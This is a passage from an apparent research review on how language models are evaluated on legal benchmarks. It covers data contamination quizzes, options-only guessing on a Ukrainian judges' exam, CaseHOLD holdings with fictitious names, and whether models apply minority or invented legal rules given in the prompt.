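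Kordjamshidi and colleagues argue that contamination inflates SARA scores, but acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause. General ability could produce the same pattern, because a stronger model computes tax better and may also be better at telling an original text from an altered one, even if it has never seen either. Their experiments with changed figures and rules, which come later, test more directly whether the SARA scores depend on memory.

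### Can strong models spot an original they have never seen?

Language models can pick out an original passage from among paraphrases better than chance without having trained on it, at least when the passage comes from a book. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) gave OpenAI models passages of about 110 words from technical books, each alongside three paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed the four options in all 24 possible orders to remove the effect of position. On books published after the models' training data ended, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time, GPT-4o mini 57%, and GPT-4o 78%, compared with 25% for guessing.

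The training data of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ends in the same month, so the 21-point gap between them on unseen books probably reflects a difference in ability. Two of the books turned out to overlap with older material, so some of the unseen passages may not have been entirely new, but this is unlikely to explain a score of 78%.

Rosenblat and colleagues therefore test whether a model does better on older books, which it could have seen, than on newer books, which it could not. GPT-4o did better on the older books when tested on paywalled text. For a random pair of one older and one newer book, its recognition rate was higher on the older one about 82% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Because there were only five newer books, the plausible range is wide, from 60% to 96%. The figure for GPT-4o mini was 56%. This comparison can reveal memory even in a model that is good at spotting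 originals, but it requires unseen texts, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues report no quiz on tax cases that their models could not have seen.

Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, raise a similar objection to the synonym quiz. Altered copies often read less naturally than the original, which makes the original easier to identify. They also trained a Llama 2 model on known portions of several tests and gave it the quiz before and after. Training on every question in their MMLU test set raised its quiz score only from 29% to 33%. Its quiz score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 37% after it trained on a quarter of them.

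Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz had worked well in a similar experiment. The results may differ because Samuel and colleagues kept the questions in the training text but replaced the answers with newly written solutions. Companies often train models on solutions of this kind, so the quiz could easily miss contamination that matters. Samuel and colleagues also found little agreement among five detection methods. The highest correlation between any two was 0.32.

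A careful reader who has never seen SARA could also find the original in the quiz by comparing the four options. Suppose the original reads "No other taxpayer claims a deduction for Alice in 2015." One copy changes "other" to "additional", one changes "claims" to "takes", and one changes "in" to "during". Only the original then has the most common word in every place. The chance correction would not remove this advantage, because the preliminary quiz has no original to find. This method works only if the copies change different words. Claude was instructed to write them that way but may not always have done so.

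GPT-4o's results suggest that the rival explanation accounts for only part of the findings. GPT-4o picked 78% of the originals from unseen books but at most 29% from SARA, which has been public since 2020. The tighter rules for rewriting tax items and the option to answer "none" seem to have removed most of the clues that it could use on the books. It is unknown whether they also removed the clues that Gemini 3 Pro could use. Gemini's score of over 90% probably reflects some memory of SARA, but measuring how much would require unseen tax cases.

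### Recognising the case behind the question

A model may have read the case that a CaseHOLD question quotes, even if it has never seen the question. The questions come from published US court opinions, which nobody can copyright and which several websites reproduce. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with 500 appeals cases in which another model first changed the names of all the people and companies, because the models under test had "almost certainly seen the original opinion".

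Each CaseHOLD passage has a blank where the court stated the holding of a case it cited, and a model that remembers that case could fill the blank from the case's name. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested this by telling GPT-4o mini to replace every case name and citation with a plausible fictitious one and leave the legal discussion unchanged. For example, *Harmon v. OKI Systems* became *Taylor v. XYZ Corp.*

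Arvin scored the answers with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five answer positions. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it chose that position with how often it chose that position when the correct answer was there. On CaseHOLD, macro F1 is almost the same as accuracy. GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Most of the other 12% must have moved between two wrong options or cancelled one another out, with some changing from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

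Arvin calls the result reassuring but not conclusive. The typical rewrite changed only about a tenth of the passage. If GPT-4o had memorised the opinion, including the missing words, the rest of the passage might still have been enough for it to recall them. Fictitious names test whether a model needs to recognise the cited case, but a model could pass that test while still recognising the passage.

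A model can often answer a question without recognising it or the case it quotes. One of Arvin's sample questions concerns the Coast Guard's power to stop and search ships, and only one of the five options mentions searches on the high seas. All eight models he tested chose that option. They probably needed only to match the topic, so a good score under fictitious names does not prove that a model carried out legal analysis.

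### Knowing a holding without relying on it

In October 2026, Demir repeated the experiment with newer models and separately measured how much of the case law they could recall. He drew 500 CaseHOLD items and kept the 406 whose rewrites stayed close to the original, according to an automatic check. He gave each model the items in four forms: as published, with fictitious names and citations, without the cited case's citation, and with only that citation. Four of the ten models are "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing would score 20%.

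| Model | Type | Original | Fictitious names | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 86.2% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 63.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 45.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 53.0% |
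| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 78.1% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 77.6% | 72.7% | 74.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 73.8% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 73.4% | 67.7% | 71.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 70.7% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 34.7% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74.4% of the time from the citation alone. Some of these answers may be informed guesses, because a citation usually includes the parties' names, and a case called *US Wats, Inc. v. AT&T Co.* probably involves telephone charges. The strongest models can still clearly recall a lot of case law, but no model's score fell by more than 5.7 points when the names were fictitious, or by more than 5.2 when the citation was missing.

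These results are compatible because the passage and the citation often lead to the same answer. For example, a lawyer may know that *Hertz* defines a company's principal place of business. If she reads a passage about where a company's senior officers work, with the name of the cited case covered up, she can still pick the right holding because she can infer from the passage what the case was about. She would need her knowledge of *Hertz* only if the passage left the holding unclear.

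Knowing the cited cases rarely made a difference to Gemini's answers. With the citation removed, it missed 16.5% of the items. Its citation-only score, corrected for guessing with the same formula as for the quiz, is (0.744 − 0.20) / 0.80, so it knew roughly 68% of the holdings. If it knew the same share of the holdings in the items it had missed, and always used that knowledge, restoring the citation would have added about 11 points, but it added only 5.2. Perhaps the items that the passage leaves unclear also tend to cite obscure cases, or perhaps Gemini follows the passage even when it knows the case. The scores can't separate these explanations.

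Demir's results also don't show that a model makes no use of its memory when the citation is there. It might use the citation when it can and rely on the passage when it can't, with little change in accuracy. Demir also accepts that the passages themselves may have been in his models' training data. His results do establish that most correct answers on CaseHOLD don't require the model to recognise the cited case.

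### When the right holding is missing

A model that can recall the holding, or work it out from the passage, should detect when it is missing from the options. Demir tested this on all 5,314 items in CaseHOLD's test set. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every item also had a sixth option, to be chosen if none of the listed holdings was the court's.

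The six generative models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o mini) of the altered items. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 81%. In one item, the court declines to create a new remedy because it would be fairer to one side. The replacement holding was about whether a late claim and a late request for a remedy should be treated differently. All six generative models chose it, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

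The replacements were no more tempting than CaseHOLD's own wrong options, since their wording was about as close to the correct holding. A few may have been defensible answers, because courts in different cases often make similar points, but that can hardly explain error rates this high.

Models could avoid these errors by choosing "none" more often, but they would then reject more correct holdings. The decision model Jev picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the altered items, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was present. No generative model did so in more than 8% of those items. The generative models also ran with little reasoning, on the lowest setting above off where they had one, and more reasoning might have helped.

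A model that relied on recall of the cited case should have detected that the correct holding was missing, because the holding it recalled would not have matched any option. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the most holdings from their citations and, among the generative models, detected a missing holding most often. The others don't follow this pattern. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified more holdings than Mistral Small but detected a missing one about half as often.

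Most of the generative models seem to compare the options and pick the one that fits the passage best, even if it doesn't fit well. This works on the standard test because the correct holding is always among the five options, but a lawyer searching for authority has no guarantee that any of the cases she finds is correct. She may not be able to tell from the model's confidence either. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state how sure it was of each answer. When no holding was correct and it picked one anyway, its average confidence was 91%.

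## Picking the right option without seeing the question

Most of the models in Demir's missing-holding test seemed to compare the options and pick the one that fitted best. On some exams, a model can do this without reading the question. The options-only test hides the question to measure how often this happens.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, adapted this options-only test for language models from earlier work on smaller systems. They showed four open models a few solved examples without the questions, then gave them only the options from three general tests. In 11 of the 12 model-test pairs, the model scored clearly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. One of the tests was MMLU, but its law questions are pooled with those from 56 other subjects.

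They then looked for explanations, starting with memorisation. They showed the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat chance. The models barely did, but this is evidence only against memory of the letter, because a model that had learned the wording of the correct answer and not its position would also do no better than chance.

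A second explanation is that models compare the options. On MMLU and a school science test, the models did worse when they had to judge each option separately. Some could also infer the missing question. From the options glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle and apple core, one model guessed that the question was about what is biodegradable. The real question asked which would decay fastest. Balepur and colleagues examined 43 science items for which Llama 2 had invented an answerable question and then picked the correct option. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original.

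### Reading only the options of a judges' exam item

The Ukrainian item on what a child under 14 may do alone shows how this could work in law. The options are (A) exercise property rights in intellectual work, (B) dispose of a bank deposit in the child's own name, (C) perform minor everyday transactions, and (D) perform various everyday transactions.

Suppose a Ukrainian lawyer sees these four options without the question. She recognises C as the phrase in article 31 of the Civil Code, and she doubts that any statute would use the vague wording of D. A also looks wrong, because article 31 gives young children the personal rights in their work, not the property rights. B is harder to dismiss, because article 32 gives that right to teenagers from 14 to 17, and she can't tell which age group the question is about. But C and D are so alike that the examiner probably wrote one by altering the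 other, so she picks C.

She used her knowledge of the code to narrow four options to two, then relied on exam technique to choose between them. The question would have given the child's age, which determines the correct answer.

### Filtering out the items that a model can guess

Ovcharov ran the options-only test on all 11,990 items in the judges' exam bank. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's options eight times, shuffled each time, and it chose the correct option in 38.3% of trials. Its successes were concentrated in certain items. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas guessing would produce less than one on average. It was wrong all eight times on 3,517, about three times as many as guessing would produce, probably because a wrong option looked more plausible than the correct one.

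To remove items that a model can guess, Ovcharov dropped every item that Haiku had answered correctly without the question at least five times out of eight. Random guessing would do this on only 2.7% of items. He also dropped nine items with too few readable replies. Haiku scored 20.4% without the question on the remaining 8,128 items. This is below chance because the filter removed items where Haiku tended to pick the correct option and kept those where it tended to pick a wrong one.

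GPT-5.6 was not used in the filtering, and it chose the correct answer in 51.5% of the remaining items without seeing the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%. On a sample of 200 items that the filter had removed, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%. Weighting its two results by the number of items in each group suggests that it could answer about 60% of the whole bank from the options alone.

The items that Haiku's filter removed were also easy for other models. Eleven of the twelve others in Ovcharov's first round scored between 52% and 79% on them. But an item that Haiku can't guess may still be easy for a model that knows more law. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies. He also predicts that stronger models will find the correct option in items that today's models can't guess, though he calls this a conjecture.

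He also replaced the distractors in 197 items with the correct answers to other questions in the same field, matched for type and length. Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is again too far below chance. The new distractors resembled one another and left the key as the odd one out, so Sonnet tended to avoid it. A candidate who noticed this pattern could exploit it by choosing the odd one out.

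In the same experiment, Sonnet also answered with the question shown. Its accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 74.6% when the distractors were changed so that nearly every option was a legally correct answer to some question. Sonnet therefore can't have found the right option by looking for the only true statement. The task may still have been easy, since some of the new distractors were probably off topic.

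### Separating recognition from a habit of choosing one letter

A model can beat chance on an options-only test without using the content of the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered items, higher than most of the other models. It answered A to 92% of them, and A happened to be the correct answer to 29.0%.

To correct for such habits, Ovcharov calculates what a model's mix of letters would earn if it had nothing to do with the content. He multiplies the share of answers at each letter by the share of keys at that letter, then adds the four products. For Llama this gives

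0.92 × 0.290 + 0.00 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

With unrounded shares, the result is 28.7%. Llama therefore scores only half a percentage point more than its habit alone would produce. Without the correction, it would appear to recognise some of the answers.

The table shows the results for nine models on the filtered items. Some differences are 0.1 off because of rounding.

| Model | Most frequent letter | Score without the question | Expected from habit | Excess (points) |
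|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | B or C (27% each) | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A (28%) | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | B (32%) | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | D (42%) | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A (92%) | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | B (59%) | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| GPT-4o | C (35%) | 26.3% | 25.0% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | D (35%) | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |
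| Claude Haiku 4.5 | B (44%) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Ten other models scored within 1.6 points of what they would have scored from habit alone. So on this filtered bank, only four of the eighteen models not used in the filtering gained much from seeing the options.

Ovcharov checked the result with a second method, which removes the effect of a model's preference for certain letters. He took 400 of the filtered items and placed the key at A, then at B, C and D, keeping the distractors in the same order. A model that ignored the content and chose A 10% of the time, B 20%, C 30% and D 40% would be right 10% of the time when the key was at A, 20% when it was at B, and so on. Whatever the model's preference, these four accuracies would sum to 100% and average 25%, because it always chooses one of the four letters. A sum clearly above 100% means that the content influenced the choice.

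Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred some answer positions over others, choosing the first option 7.7% of the time and the last 45.0%. It was right in 12.2% of items when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Both figures are higher than its position preference alone would produce, and its accuracy averaged 35.7% across the four positions. GPT-5.6 was right about half the time wherever the correct answer was, averaging 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro, which Ovcharov included for comparison, averaged 27.1%, which is within the margin of error of chance (25%).

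Shuffling the options, the usual remedy for a model's habit of favouring certain positions, would therefore make Sonnet's score fairer but would not stop GPT-5.6 from recognising the correct option.

### Could the models remember the exam?

The bank and its answers have been public since July 2024, so the models with a large excess may have learned the items in training. Ovcharov first looked at GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ends in October 2023. Its excess was only 1.2 points, as we would expect if the high-excess models had memorized the items. But GPT-4o is also weaker than the four models that did well, so its small excess could be due to lower ability instead.

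He then tested recall directly on a sample of items. In one test, he hid a distractor and asked the model to reproduce it, as in the MMLU audit. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of 406 items, and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. GPT-4o refused most requests but succeeded on 5.1% of those it attempted. Those successes cover only about four items, but they suggest that a model can sometimes guess a distractor it has never seen.

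Even if Gemini had memorised the 8.6% of items whose distractor it reproduced, knowing those answers instead of guessing among four options would explain only about 6 points of its 24-point excess. Without the question, Gemini was also 3 points less accurate on these items than on the rest, and the result for GPT-5.4 was similar. These groups are small, though, and the plausible range for Gemini's difference runs from 20 points lower to 14 points higher.

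In another test, the models saw the question without the options and had to state the answer. Gemini came very close to the official wording on 19.4% of questions, GPT-5.4 on 7.8% and GPT-4o on 5.2%. When a model came this close on a question, it was slightly more likely to pick the correct answer to that question when shown only the options. This link was clearest for GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o had probably never seen the question bank, knowledge of Ukrainian law is a better explanation for the link than recall of the questions.

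Ovcharov reports no evidence that recall explains the excess. That is a fair reading, but a model may recognise a text that it can't recite, as the quizzes with altered copies suggest. He also tested only three models for recall, and they didn't include GPT-5.6, which had the largest excess.

Ovcharov also considered whether the examiners had copied the correct answers from statutes and made up the wrong ones. He searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of every option. In 19.6% of items the search found exactly one option, which was the correct answer about two-thirds of the time. Ovcharov counts this as 12.8% correct overall and notes that it is below chance, but he scores all the other items as wrong. Guessing on those items would bring the total to about 33%, not far below Haiku's 38.3%.

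Matching options to the text of statutes would therefore be a useful strategy, but it is less clear whether models use it. In a small sample, Haiku did somewhat better when the correct option was a verbatim quotation and Sonnet did somewhat worse, but both differences could be due to chance.

### How much the question adds

GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on the 400 filtered items with the question and 52.4% without it. Corrected for blind guessing, these scores suggest that it could identify the correct option for about 94% of the items with the question and about 36% from the options alone. Option recognition therefore can't account for its whole score, since on this estimate the question made the difference for more than half of the items.

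It may not even account for the other 36%. The options-only test shows that GPT-5.6 could have answered those items without the question, but the model may well use the question when it is given.

Ovcharov also asked Sonnet to reason step by step before answering. With the question, its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Without the question, it rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. He argues that reasoning helps only when there is a question to reason about. This is plausible, but 400 items are too few to show that a gain of 6.7 points differs from one of 4.5 points.

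### Is recognising true law a kind of legal knowledge?

It seems odd to penalise a candidate for spotting the only option that states the law correctly. Someone who knows that article 31 allows "minor" transactions knows what the examiner wanted to test. The item contains no facts to apply the rule to, and the question only identifies the relevant rule. For items like this, picking the right option without seeing the question may be good evidence of legal knowledge.

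Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for general tests in *BenchMarker*. They ask models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and treat the item as flawed only if the models choose the correct answer but guess the wrong question. In one example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shallow cue, whereas one that picks it after inferring a question about recycling has more or less answered the original item.

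The same check would be useful on the judges' exam. If GPT-5.6 were given the four options about the child and guessed that the question concerned the rights of young children, it would probably have recognised article 31. If it guessed an unrelated topic and still chose C, the wording would be a more likely explanation for its choice.

A model might reject "various everyday transactions" because the phrase doesn't sound like a statute, without knowing what the statute allows. Recognizing legal style is useful for passing exams but much less useful to a client. The simplest cues help little in the Ukrainian question bank. Always choosing the option with the most words would score 30.1%, and always choosing the longest, 27.8%.

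The options may also contain subtler cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes training DeBERTa, a small model with about 500 million parameters, only on the answer options of general tests. The model learned to pick the correct answer in new MMLU items often enough to show that the options contain usable patterns, but it could not learn to do so on tests with ten options. A similar experiment on the judges' exam would help show how well a model can do there with little knowledge of law. It would also help to test Ukrainian lawyers on the options alone, which nobody has done.

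Real legal knowledge of this kind is only part of what an exam score is supposed to show. A candidate who recognises a true rule hasn't shown that she can tell when it applies. In the child's case, the bank deposit rule is also true, and only the child's age makes it irrelevant. If the child were 15, a candidate who picks the rule that sounds most familiar could easily miss that the answer had changed.

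### Options that contain no law

Ovcharov gave the same test to GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6, using 1,655 four-option items from the Swiss law exams in LEXam. Without the question, both models scored 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. With the question, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2%.

The difference comes from LEXam's options, which only refer to numbered statements in the question and are at most 33 characters long. Fan and colleagues also chose the wrong combinations at random, which removes a common clue. Examiners often write wrong options by changing one part of the correct one, so a candidate can look for the option that has most in common with the others.

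Ovcharov rightly concludes that the format protects LEXam from option recognition, but deleting the question from a LEXam item also deletes the statements of law. In the Ukrainian judges' exam, those statements are in the options, so the model can still read them. Some LEXam statements come from true-or-false questions that had no story, so a model could judge them by recognising true law, as it might in the judges' exam. A fairer comparison would keep the numbered statements and hide only the story and the instructions.

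LEXam's format still has an advantage over the usual one. In the judges' exam, a model can compare "minor" with "various" and choose the better phrase. In LEXam it has to decide whether each statement is correct, often without a rival version beside it. With more options it has to get more of these decisions right, and all seven models that Fan and colleagues tested on the 385 altered items lost accuracy:

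| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |

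The options contain no law, so models can't be losing these points because the correct one has become harder to recognise. The size of the loss varies between models. DeepSeek-V3 ranks third with four options and last with 32. After allowing for blind guesses, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 solve similar shares of the items with four options, about 45% and 43%, but with 32 options their shares fall to about 13% and 23%.

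### What to expect from US bar questions

There seems to be no published options-only test that covers only US bar questions. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, assembled questions from past bar exams and a 2013 practice book that could be used for one. They warn that the past exam questions also appear in a training set distributed with MMLU, so models may have learned them. Anyone who ran the test would also need to check whether models recall the questions.

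Most bar exam options combine an outcome with a reason, unlike the bare references in LEXam or the plain statements of law in the judges' exam. In the lawnmower item, for example, a law student who saw only the four options would have a good chance of choosing C, "Yes, because her acceptance took effect when she posted it." That option states the mailbox rule, while A and D rest on mistakes about the law.

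An examiner could prevent this by rewriting two of the options. A could become "No, because he withdrew the offer before she posted her acceptance," and C could become "Yes, because she posted her acceptance before he withdrew the offer." Both reasons would then apply the same valid rule, so only the times given in the story would show which is right.

Without the question, models would probably do worse on items like the rewritten one than on the judges' exam. So how much of a bar score comes from recognizing the right option probably depends on how many wrong options misstate the law and how many misstate the facts.

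## Applying a legal rule that is rare or invented

The familiar rule is correct on most bar exam questions. To test whether a model applies a familiar rule instead of the one it is given, researchers need questions on which the familiar rule gives the wrong answer.

### Why differences between states help

Each US state has its own law on contracts, evidence and employment, so courts in two states can hear the same facts, reach opposite results and both be right. A rule that most states follow probably appears most often in the opinions, textbooks and websites that models learn from. These differences between states allow a natural experiment in which a researcher keeps the facts fixed, swaps one state's rule for another's and tests whether a model's accuracy depends on how common the rule is.

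Doyle and Tucker tested models in three areas of law: damages (the money a court awards), hearsay (evidence of what someone said outside court) and noncompete agreements (promises not to work for a rival after leaving a job). For each area, they used 8 to 12 fact patterns, simple enough that the answer was certain and built so that changing the rule changes the outcome. In every prompt, they told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then gave it a majority rule, a minority rule or a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted.

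Here is a made-up noncompete case, written as an illustration of the method:

> Dana's contract with a hair salon barred her from working at any other salon within five miles for three years after she left. She resigned on 1 March 2026 and now works at a salon two miles away. Both sides agree that five miles is a reasonable distance and that one year is the longest reasonable period. Is Dana barred from working at the new salon, and if so, until when?

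| Rule in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Majority: a court enforces a noncompete clause as far as it is reasonable and cuts back the rest | Yes, until 1 March 2027 |
| Minority: a noncompete clause is void, however reasonable it is | No |
| Hypothetical: a noncompete clause binds an employee who resigns for the full period in the contract, and never binds one whom the employer dismissed | Yes, until 1 March 2029 |

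The first rule resembles the law in most states, and the second resembles the law in California and a few others. The second rule is the easiest of the three to apply, because the miles and years don't matter. A model that reads it and still answers "until 1 March 2027" has applied the law of other states.

### Familiarity or interference?

The models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones. This order has at least two possible explanations.

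One possible explanation is familiarity: the more text a model has seen about a rule, the better it applies that rule. This would explain why models did best on majority rules. But they should also have done worst on hypothetical rules, which no state's cases discuss, and they didn't, so familiarity alone can't explain the results. Doyle and Tucker suggest that more common rules interfere with uncommon rules that contradict them. On this account, when a model is told that noncompete clauses are void, what it has learned about "reasonable" clauses still biases its answer toward enforcing them.

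Dana's invented rule also contradicts the majority rule, so interference explains the observed order only if a real minority rule evokes the majority rule more strongly than an invented one does. This is plausible because textbooks and judges usually introduce a minority rule as an exception to the majority rule, so the two often appear in the same paragraph, whereas an invented rule does not appear in these texts.

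The wrong answers could test this idea. If the majority rule interferes, models that get Dana's case wrong under the minority rule should mostly answer 2027. If the unfamiliar rule merely confuses them, some should answer 2029.

The experiment is also small. Three areas with 8 to 12 fact patterns each make 24 to 36 questions for each kind of rule. If a model answers 80% of 30 questions correctly, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points, although using the same facts under every rule makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The number of rules may matter more than the number of fact patterns. If each area supplies a single minority rule, the result for minority rules depends on only three rules, and one badly worded rule could change how the kinds of rule rank. Testing more models would not fix this, because they would all be given the same wording.

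Both explanations predict that models will do best on majority rules, so the only evidence for interference is that models did better on hypothetical rules than on minority rules. If there were no real difference between those two, models would still do better on the hypothetical rules about half the time by chance. The finding does not yet establish interference, but it is a good reason to run a larger experiment with dozens of rules.

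Doyle and Tucker recommend testing models on hypothetical rules, because models can't have memorised them and law schools also test students this way. But if their finding that models do better on invented rules than on rare real ones holds up, a test made only of invented rules would overstate how well models apply the unusual law of real states.

### Do models do worse in some places?

People who ask a chatbot about their own situation rarely state the rule, so the model first has to find the right local law. *Place Matters* (2025) compares three models' answers to legal questions set in different places, including Los Angeles and London. For a given question and place, all three models named the same law about 40% of the time and the same provision 8% of the time. Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist.

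Disagreement doesn't always mean error, because several laws can apply to one question. The models answered family law questions about Los Angeles mostly from the California Family Code, while for London they drew on several statutes. Agreement will be higher where the relevant law is in one code, even if the models are equally good at applying the law of both places.

Accuracy also varies between US states when a model can look up the law. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tests models on state labour law after a search program adds passages from the state's code to the prompt. Average F1, which penalises both missed answers and false ones, ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Virginia has far more people than Arkansas and probably more text about its law, so if accuracy depended only on familiarity, models should do better on Virginia. How a state organises its code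 may matter more when a model works from retrieved text, because a search can miss a rule that is spread over several chapters.

### Statutes made of nonsense words

Researchers were testing models on invented law before anyone compared the states. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, first gave GPT-3 the tax questions in SARA. They then found that GPT-3 already knew something about the statutes. Shown the text of the nine sections that SARA uses, it gave the correct section number for eight. For a random sample from the whole US Code it managed this only 13% of the time. They had no way to measure how much this knowledge affected its SARA score, so they wrote a program that generates statutes out of nonsense words. Here is a new example in the same form:

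> (a) A "varnel" is any tospick or any glane.
>
> (b) A "tospick" is any murrid or any feska.
>
> (c) A "glane" is any podry or any hiln.
>
> Nina is a podry. Does subsection (b) apply to her?

The answer is no, because a podry is a glane, and subsection (c) defines glanes. GPT-3 answered 78% of questions about statutes of this size correctly, where guessing would get 50%. In nearly all its errors, it said that a provision applied when it did not. Across the statutes with nonsense words, it made this mistake on about half the questions where the provision did not apply. Small changes in the question's wording moved its accuracy between 52% and 77%.

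GPT-3 did no better when the same definitions were written as numbered sentences, so the legal format did not cause its errors. Interference can't explain them either, because no better-known law defines a podry differently. GPT-3 improved when it was first shown two solved examples. It then correctly answered all 1,000 questions about the simplest statutes and 81% of those about the largest, which had 13 definitions. It seems to have been able to follow simple definitions once the examples made clear what the questions meant.

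GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer datasets usually alter real law instead of inventing words. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes the eviction law of New Cambria, a fictitious US state. Its statutes copy real ones but contain figures that no legislature uses, such as a notice period of 37 days or a threshold of $7,350. The dataset tests whether a model can learn new law through further training, not whether it can apply a rule given in a prompt. It also includes a useful check on what the model had learned before that training. A model that shows no preference between the real and the invented figure scores about 0.5, and one that has learned the real statute scores well below that.

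*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) includes a similar check for Chinese civil law, in which the model sees a provision and must identify which version of the law it comes from. Such a check would strengthen the experiment with state law. A majority rule can interfere only if the model knows it, so the models that know it best should make the most errors of the 2027 kind.

### When the prompt contradicts what a model has learned

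Experiments outside law show the same tendency to rely on stored knowledge, and they use many more questions. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified each model's stored answers by asking about each fact in several ways and keeping only the facts on which its answers agreed. They then gave the model a passage that supported its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the plausible contradiction gives Mars's gravity as the cause and the absurd one gives a witch's dance party.

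In one task, the models had to answer only from a passage they were given. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its belief. The gap was largest for GPT-5.2, which scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with supporting ones. Stating the instruction more forcefully changed the overall scores but not this pattern. The contradiction made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, so they could evidently find the right text.

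This result does not fit well with the order that Doyle and Tucker found. If models are less likely to follow a passage when it is less plausible, they should follow an invented legal rule less often than a real minority rule. Perhaps an invented legal rule is still quite plausible, since a rule that treats resignation and dismissal differently is far less strange than a witch's party on Phobos.

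In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise, then asked whether one event causes another. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, the models were right at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, for example that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was 60% to 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, for example that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. This order matches Doyle and Tucker's legal result if an invented rule counts as something new and a minority rule as a contradiction. Dana's invented rule does some of both, because it makes dismissal matter and removes the one-year limit.

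Yamin and colleagues explain why such questions are hard with the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy," a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. Legal hypotheticals require the same thing. In Dana's case, a model has to drop the usual law on noncompete clauses but keep the usual law on what counts as a resignation.

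Some of the errors may come from ambiguous questions. If a prompt states that heavy rain expands deserts and then asks whether heavy rain helps cacti grow, a careful person might be unsure whether to answer for the imagined world or the real one. An exam question that begins "assume that" removes this doubt.

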